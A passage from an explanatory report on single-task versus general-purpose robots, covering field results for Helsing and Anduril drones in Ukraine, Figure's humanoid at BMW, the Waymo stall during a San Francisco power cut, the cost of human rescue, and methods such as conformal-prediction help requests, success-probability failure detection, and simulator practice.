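|---|---|---|
| Trials in Germany, the UK and Kenya | Hit rate close to 100% | Helsing |
| Front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment | 25% of drones could launch | German Defence Ministry |
| Use in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 attempts, or 36% | Ukrainian document |
| Later missions in Ukraine | Up to 70% successful | The New York Times |

The rows measure different things, since a drone that never launches may not count as a miss. Also, with only fourteen attempts, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%, but not close to 100%.

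Militarnyi attributes most of the misses to an unstable video link, trouble finding targets, and touch controls that forced pilots into risky manoeuvres, rather than to Russian air defences. Sources told Bloomberg that mechanical problems with the catapult caused the launch failures. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) adds that the drones lacked some of the promised AI features, so the 14th Regiment may not have tested the system Helsing advertised.

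Helsing disputes this account. It told Ukrainska Pravda (*Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026) that it didn't know of the German presentation and denied that many drones failed on take-off. It called the documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging, and said the unit that carried out the recent front-line tests had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones.

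DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) followed a crew on a mission near Pokrovsk. The crew chose a day with good forecasts for wind, rain and cloud. On the first attempt, the motor didn't start because the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. The drone took off on the second attempt, but the sky had clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew had to abort the test. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The crew was in effect working within an operational design domain, which an enemy could exploit by moving trucks under cloud. The crew's commander also said that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to jamming.

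Jamming was the main complaint about another Western drone, the Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter from the US company Anduril. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril sent about 40 of them to Ukraine in 2022, where Russian jamming frustrated the soldiers who used them. Anduril says it has since produced an updated model (Battle Updates, 2025).

Anduril's attack drone, the Altius, crashed twice in US Air Force tests in November 2025. Unlike failures that follow a good test record, these crashes happened during testing. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that such incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that test failures were an intentional part of development. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company has supplied hundreds of drones to Ukraine since 2022, including about 100 Altius drones.

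### What the front supplies that a test range cannot

Bad first results at the front can also lead to a much better machine. A drone that flies real missions faces weather, jamming and targets in their actual proportions, so the test distribution P is the same as the field distribution Q, and the measured success rate needs no correction for a shift. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a sergeant in the unit that DW visited, said that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first. The company responded to the soldiers' feedback, and the HF-1 has since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. This is one unit's view, and Kyiv Post reports that others in Ukraine criticised the HF-1 as expensive and ineffective.

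The HX-2 may be following a similar course. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that more Ukrainian units near the front want it. Channel 24 cites sources in Ukraine's defence establishment who say that crews have flown thousands of combat missions with it since October 2025 and that it resists jamming well. That contrasts with what the commander near Pokrovsk said earlier in 2026. Helsing may have improved the drone since then, as it told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to Russia's changing electronic warfare. But Channel 24 also cites Defense Express's warning that outsiders can hardly verify the claims.

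Engineers have also made drones less dependent on the radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that navigate by recognising landmarks on the ground. Jammers can't block this kind of navigation because it relies on a camera instead of radio, but cloud, darkness or fresh snow might.

The front also offers scale. Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 American Hornet attack drones in the summer of 2026 alone, according to Channel 24. That figure counts launches rather than hits, but no test range could produce as many attempts against a real enemy in three months. Like the HX-2, the Hornet is a narrow machine with one main task, and Ukrainian forces presumably find it useful, since they order thousands.

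But these data come from one war, and the enemy in it keeps changing. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a military could get good test data for a system it meant to use in the Russia-Ukraine war, but not for a war it was only planning for in peacetime. The Kyiv Independent reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, whose US corps has worked with Ukraine on AI, called the war "our laboratory". Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument implies that years of revision there could overfit a weapon to Ukrainian fields and Russian jammers, just as tuning can overfit it to a test site.

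Armies outside the war still have to rely mostly on trials. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that two German attack drones passed live-fire tests in November 2026 and that the first deliveries should follow before the end of the year. The HX-2 had done well in earlier trials, but the first crews to use it at the front had trouble launching it from the catapult.

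## How are single-task robots made to work in the open, and when are they the better choice?

Companies usually deploy single-task robots before the robots can handle every situation. To compensate, they rebuild the workplace around the robot, limit where it goes, keep a person on call, make it stop when something looks wrong, or let it practise where it will work. Most companies combine several of these measures, and each can fail.

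### Fitting the workplace to the robot

The oldest measure is also by far the most common. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots handle parts or tend machines, and 16% weld or solder.

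The humanoid market is tiny by comparison. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That is roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of them weren't doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data.

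Figure 02, one of the few humanoids with a long factory record, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, a frame that holds them for welding. Ordinary six-axis industrial robots then welded the parts. Figure 02 had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in about two seconds. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time.

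The robot had a human shape, but it was working as a specialist in a controlled environment. The parts came in known types from known places, the fixture didn't move, and a door opened when it was time to load. Neither Figure's account nor BMW's release describes any changes to the plant for the pilot, so it is unclear how much rebuilding the robot saved or required. A human worker normally does this loading, so the station already suited a machine with two arms and a person's reach.

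Figure's targets for the job were a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. A ten-hour shift has about 428 cycles at that speed, so the accuracy target allows around four bad loads per shift. Figure published no results for any of the three targets, but its totals allow a rough check on speed. The robot loaded 90,000 parts, or 30,000 cycles, in 1,250 hours of running time, which averages 150 seconds per cycle. That is well above 84 seconds, but it doesn't prove that the robot missed the target, because it may have spent much of that time waiting for the line.

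The pilot was also smaller than some of the publicity suggested. In February 2025, Figure's Brett Adcock said that a "fleet" of its robots was already working for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March, when a single robot began doing the same limited task in live production. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots over its 11 months.

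BMW's next step relies less on arranging the surroundings for the robot. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the newer Figure 03 will pick unsorted components out of large containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The robot will have to find and identify each part, but the trolley, the collection point and the order will still be fixed.

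A company can't easily fit the workplace to the robot when the workplace belongs to someone else. A carmaker can bolt down a fixture, but a cleaning company can't ask its customers to keep their towels in the same place. Adapting the workplace also gets expensive when the product changes often, since each new part may need a new fixture and program. IFR expects easier programming and system integration to lower that cost and let robots do factory jobs they don't do today.

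### Limiting where it works

A robotaxi company can't rebuild a city, so it limits its cars to streets and conditions they can handle. This works well while conditions on those streets stay roughly as the company expected, which they did not on 20 December 2025.

A power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and put out the traffic lights along major roads. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

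According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' software was already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it crosses, which goes to a person, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

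A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis then blocked others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may be bad at that.

An operational design domain usually describes what one vehicle can handle, and each dark junction was probably within that description. The support behind the fleet failed, and that support depended on how many cars needed it at once. A company could include this in its limits too, for instance by pausing the service when more than a certain number of signals are dark. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since been giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively.

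That change reduces the number of questions by having the software make more decisions alone. It is reasonable if the answer was nearly always "go", but it removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having. Outsiders can't judge the change without knowing how often the person answering disagreed with the car, which Waymo doesn't report.

### Letting a person take over

Human help ranges from answering a question to controlling every movement. A Waymo car drives itself and occasionally requests human guidance. People control nearly every movement of remotely operated robots in war, and of home robots whose operators do the chores through the robots' cameras and hands.

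The robotics company 1X opened orders for such a robot, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000. It said owners could schedule sessions in which an employee would guide the robot through a chore it hadn't learned, which would also help the robot learn. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, who tried NEO before the launch, didn't see it do anything autonomously. This arrangement gives a robot a human's range of judgement from the first day, but the owner has to let a stranger see inside the house, and the company has to pay an employee to guide the robot.

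Help also has to arrive in time, and it may not when many robots get into trouble for the same reason, because a queue can form quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 200 requests an hour, or 100 minutes of work. Two people could just about handle that, but a cautious company would employ ten.

Now the lights go out, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. Ten people can give 1,200 answers an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one about every 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, so the cars stand still 80% of the time even though the company has five times the staff it normally needs.

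A power cut, a software fault or a snowstorm affects the whole fleet, so all the robots may need human help at once, which would hardly ever happen if they failed independently. Staffing for an average day is not enough when this happens. In war, an enemy can also cut off help by jamming the radio just when the robots need it.

### What human help costs

Even on ordinary days, labour can cancel out much of what a robot saves. If a robot attempts N tasks a day, succeeds with probability p, and each failure takes a person m minutes to put right, the daily labour is:

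H = N(1 − p)m

The table uses 200 tasks a day and five minutes per rescue. The last column shows how many robots one person could look after in an eight-hour shift if no two needed help at the same time.

| Success rate | Rescues a day | Labour per robot | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 88 | 7 hours 20 minutes | 1 |
| 95% | 10 | 50 minutes | 9 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 minutes | 48 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 1 minute | 480 |

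At the 56% rate Figure reported for Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes, the robot would need an attendant almost full-time. This is only an illustration, because Figure counted a room with one toy left on the floor as a failure, and picking up one toy takes less than five minutes.

If a person could do each task by hand in t minutes, a robot that succeeds with probability p and needs m minutes of human help after each failure saves labour only when (1 − p)m is less than t. For a two-minute task and a five-minute rescue, the robot has to succeed more than 60% of the time. At 56%, the person would finish sooner by doing all 200 tasks by hand, which would take 6 hours 40 minutes.

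Raising a robot's success rate from 95% to 99% cuts the labour of handling its failures by four fifths, so one person can cover about five times as many robots. A specialist that reaches 99% at one job can therefore be worth much more to an employer than a generalist that does 20 jobs at 90%, unless the employer needs all 20.

The formula also assumes that someone knows when the robot has failed. If the robot can't detect its own failures, a person has to watch it all day or find them afterwards, so even a 99% success rate saves much less than the table suggests.

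### Asking before acting

A robot that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask. A network's raw confidence score is a poor guide because it may be high even when the answer is wrong. KnowNo, a method that researchers from Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to turn these scores into a rule with a guaranteed error rate.

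Take a kitchen robot that someone has told to put the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works roughly like this:

1. A language model lists several possible next actions, such as picking up the plastic bowl, the metal bowl or the sponge, and gives each a probability. The list also includes the option that none of the others is right.
2. Beforehand, the engineers have collected N example situations in which they know the right action. For each one, they calculate a score, s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right action). A high score means that the model did badly.
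3. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the threshold q.
4. In the kitchen, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − q.
5. If one action is left, the robot does it. If more than one is left, it asks a person to choose.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives 48% to the plastic bowl, 45% to the metal one and 5% to the sponge, both bowls stay on the list and the robot asks. If it gives 93% to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

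The right action is guaranteed to be on the shortened list at least 90% of the time, provided the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples. When all 100 scores are sorted, the new situation's score is then equally likely to fall in any position. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, and if it does, the right action passes the test. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a bad model produces a higher threshold, longer lists and more questions.

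Asking for a lower error rate has the same effect. At 1%, k is 99, so the threshold is the worst score among all the examples. If the model gave the right action a probability of 2% in one example, every action above 2% would stay on the list, and the robot would ask about the sponge too.

But the argument fails if the kitchen doesn't resemble the examples, because the new score may then be higher than nearly all of the old ones. The robot needs the guarantee most in these unfamiliar conditions. Like calibration, the 90% is an average over situations, so a robot that worked mostly by day could do much worse at night and still meet it.

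It also covers only the choice of action. The robot may correctly decide to pick up the plastic bowl and then drop it.

### Noticing a failure in progress

To detect the dropped bowl, the robot needs a way to estimate how the attempt is going. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents eVTA₀, a network that uses the last few camera images and the instruction to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed. eVTA₀ was designed to train robots, but a rule for when to stop an attempt needs the same estimate.

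The network learned from a robot's own successes and failures. People, or a simulator, only had to say how each attempt ended. For the last moment of an attempt, the right answer is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. For every earlier moment, the training target is a slowly updated copy of the network's own estimate one step later. Over many rounds of training, the known result spreads backwards from the end of each attempt to the beginning. This is legitimate because a correct probability of success shouldn't change on average from one step to the next:

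E[rₜ₊₁ | everything seen up to t] = rₜ

Here rₜ is the probability of success at step t. If an observer expects it to rise at the next step, it should already be higher.

Earlier networks of this kind learned mostly from expert demonstrations, in which every step brings the task closer to completion, so they tend to measure progress and can miss setbacks. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated examples, a robot lifts a bowl, places it badly and tips it over. The estimate from eVTA₀ rises with the lift, falls when the placement becomes unstable and stays low. Another network, Robometer, keeps giving high scores after the attempt has gone wrong.

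Wu and colleagues tested several networks on 400 simulated attempts from each of two benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld. The table shows how well each network distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Network | LIBERO | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to judge progress | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on each benchmark | 0.85 | 0.65 |
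| eVTA₀ | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These scores are excellent, but they are weak evidence that the detector can warn early enough to prevent a failure, because failures are easier to recognise at the end of an attempt. eVTA₀ also learned from 1,600 attempts at each benchmark's own tasks, made by the same kind of policy that produced the test attempts, so in a new kitchen it could be as unreliable as the robot it monitors.

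Longer memory didn't always help either. With more than five images, the network became worse at detecting that an attempt had started to go wrong, possibly because earlier good progress still raised its assessment of the attempt.

Someone then has to choose how low the estimated probability of success can fall before the robot stops. If the threshold is 50%, the robot will abandon some attempts that would have succeeded, and each false alarm takes as much work as a rescue. Stopping also has to be safe. An arm above a table can freeze in place, but a stationary vehicle can itself cause problems, as the San Francisco cars did.

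### Practising on the job

A robot can learn from a recurring failure instead of asking for help with it every day. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task repeatedly and changes its policy to make successful behaviour more likely. Learning from a failure is difficult because the outcome alone doesn't show which of several hundred movements caused it.

Wu and colleagues used eVTA₀ to fill that gap. At each step, the robot's reward is its estimated probability of success minus 1. The reward is close to −1 in a hopeless position and close to 0 just before success, so the robot scores higher by reaching good positions quickly.

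They tried this on a real arm that had to take a carrot from a moving conveyor belt and put it on a plate. The starting policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations. After the robot made 50 attempts, they updated eVTA₀ and then the policy, and they repeated this cycle once. They tested each version 25 times with the carrot in familiar arrangements and 25 times with it further away or turned to new angles.

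| Test | Before practice | After 50 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Carrot further away | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot at five new angles | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All unfamiliar arrangements | 8 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

The rise from 8 to 17 successes is large for so little practice, but with 25 trials, the final success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The gain was also uneven. At one of the new angles, the robot succeeded in one of four tries both before and after practice. If the practice attempts included arrangements like those in the test, the gain is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in new conditions.

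On a second task, the robot had to stack one badminton shuttlecock on another. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with the shuttlecock in a new position, up from none. With a shuttlecock of a new colour, it succeeded 9 times in 10 before practice and didn't improve.

The timing of the updates seems to matter. When the team gave another policy the same 100 carrot attempts all at once, without updating the reward network in between, it succeeded in 12 of the 25 unfamiliar trials instead of 17.

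Rewarding the wrong thing during practice can also make a robot worse. On LIBERO's ten long tasks in simulation, Wu and colleagues gave copies of one policy the same 6,400 practice attempts with different rewards. The copy that learned from eVTA₀ improved by 10.8 percentage points. The copy rewarded only for final success got 1.4 points worse, and the copy that learned from Robometer's scores got 13.8 points worse.

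A factory may accept a hundred dropped carrots, but nobody would let a robotaxi learn about pedestrians in this way. The alternative is to practise in a simulator, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, did. They first trained two vision-language-action models on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. The models then practised in the simulator, where trial and error is cheap. To stop them from learning habits that work only there, the training minimised a sum of two errors:

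L = L_practice + β L_real

The first term falls as the robot earns more reward in the simulator. The second term rises as the robot imitates the real demonstrations less closely, and β sets the weight of this term.

The table shows average success on a real robot arm over four tasks: picking and placing an object, pushing a cube, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
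|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus practice in the simulator | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Much of the gain came from the simulated demonstrations, before any practice. Practice helped most where imitation had failed. π0.5 never opened the drawer after training on real demonstrations alone, but opened it in 65% of trials after practising. Even after practice, it pushed the right cube only 18% of the time. Each drawer figure comes from 20 trials of one trained network, so the exact percentages could easily change.

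Shi and colleagues also tested π0.5 on picking and placing with unfamiliar kinds of object and unfamiliar starting positions for the arm. Performance fell least for the version that had practised, and fell a great deal for the version trained only on real demonstrations. Training on varied pictures was not enough by itself. A policy trained in a simulator with randomly changing textures, then moved straight to the real arm, succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the version that combined practice with real demonstrations.

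Real or simulated, practice produces a new network, so a robot that keeps learning at work also needs someone who keeps testing it.

### What a specialist does better

A single-task robot can have a body made for its job. A welding arm doesn't need legs, a battery or fingers, so its whole budget can go into moving a torch quickly and accurately. Even in the BMW pilot, the humanoid loaded the parts and industrial arms did the welding. According to the International Federation of Robotics, humanoids competing with traditional automation will have to match it on cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026*). The human-like body of Figure's robot also had a drawback. The company reports that the part that failed most often was the forearm, where engineers had to fit three kinds of movement, wiring and cooling.

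The robot's price is a weaker argument for single-task machines than it used to be. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values annual industrial robot installations worldwide at $16.7 billion. If that covers the roughly 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each, which is more than 1X asked for NEO. The fences, feeders and engineering around an industrial robot may cost extra. Specialists are clearly cheaper in other markets, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which cost a few hundred dollars.

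How busy a robot will be matters more than its price. Suppose a specialist costs $30,000, and a generalist costs $100,000 and works at a third of the speed. A factory with one job that keeps a specialist busy all day would need three generalists to do the same work, at ten times the price. But a small workshop may have ten different jobs that would each take a specialist half an hour a day. Ten specialists would cost $300,000 and stand idle most of the time. One generalist could do all ten jobs in 15 hours for $100,000, provided it could do them reliably.

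Single-task robots are a poor fit for most homes. A household doesn't fold enough towels to keep a towel-folding machine busy, and a separate machine for each chore would take up too much space. The robot vacuum cleaner is an exception because floors need cleaning often, the machine is small, and a missed patch does no harm.

### What a generalist saves

A robot that can use human tools and workstations also avoids some of the rebuilding. The steps between machines in a factory, such as carrying a part from a rack to a fixture, have often stayed manual because a special machine for each step wouldn't pay for itself. BMW describes humanoids as a complement to its existing automation, suited to monotonous, tiring or dangerous work. Its move from loading sheet metal to sorting components is an early sign that one kind of robot may be able to do several of these steps, although BMW is also switching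 to a newer model and the robot will have to learn the new job.

The better choice also depends on how often the product changes. A company that expects to make the same part for ten years can spread the cost of a dedicated cell over that time. If the part changes every few months, a robot that needs 20 new demonstrations and an afternoon of practice could be cheaper than a new fixture, even if it is slower.

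The argument is still mostly about the future. Bieller told The Straits Times that carmakers are piloting humanoids in single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant. Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoid shipments a year by 2030, but a sales forecast isn't evidence that the robots will do the work.

### The difficulty of testing many behaviours

Safety engineers have another reason to prefer specialists: each task a robot can do may go wrong, so each has to be tested. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. Testing one task separately in ten kinds of conditions therefore takes about 3,000 trials, or 50 hours at a minute each. Testing 50 tasks this way takes about 150,000 trials, or 15 weeks of continuous running.

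Testing switches between tasks adds far more trials. A robot with 50 tasks can go from any of them to any of the other 49, which makes 2,450 possible switches. During one of these, the robot might fail to put down a knife before picking up a child's toy. Testing each switch 300 times under just one set of conditions would take 735,000 trials, or about 17 months without a break.

A generalist can also fail by competently completing the wrong task, as π0.5 did in about a third of its one-armed tests with new kinds of object. A welding arm can't make this mistake because it has only one task. The harm such a mistake can cause depends on everything the robot can do, including tasks nobody requested.

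Updates require more testing when all the skills share one network. If a company improves the towel folding in a robot with 50 separate policies, it can retest only the towel policy. If it retrains one shared network, any of the other 49 skills may have changed, so strictly speaking it should retest them all.

The arithmetic overstates the testing needed in some ways. Many tasks share the same movements, so testers could learn about several at once. A simulator can also run thousands of trials overnight, though these are only useful if the results carry over to the real robot. Some protections don't depend on the task, such as a limit on the arm's force or the software that froze the WPI-CMU robot before it could push itself over. These can rule out certain kinds of harm without anyone listing every behaviour.

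An owner can also buy a generalist and use only a few of its skills. A hospital might allow a robot to carry linen and open doors, lock its other skills, and test those two tasks as thoroughly as it would test a specialist. The robot could later learn a third task without new hardware. Until then, the hospital would be paying for skills it didn't use and relying on the lock to keep them off.
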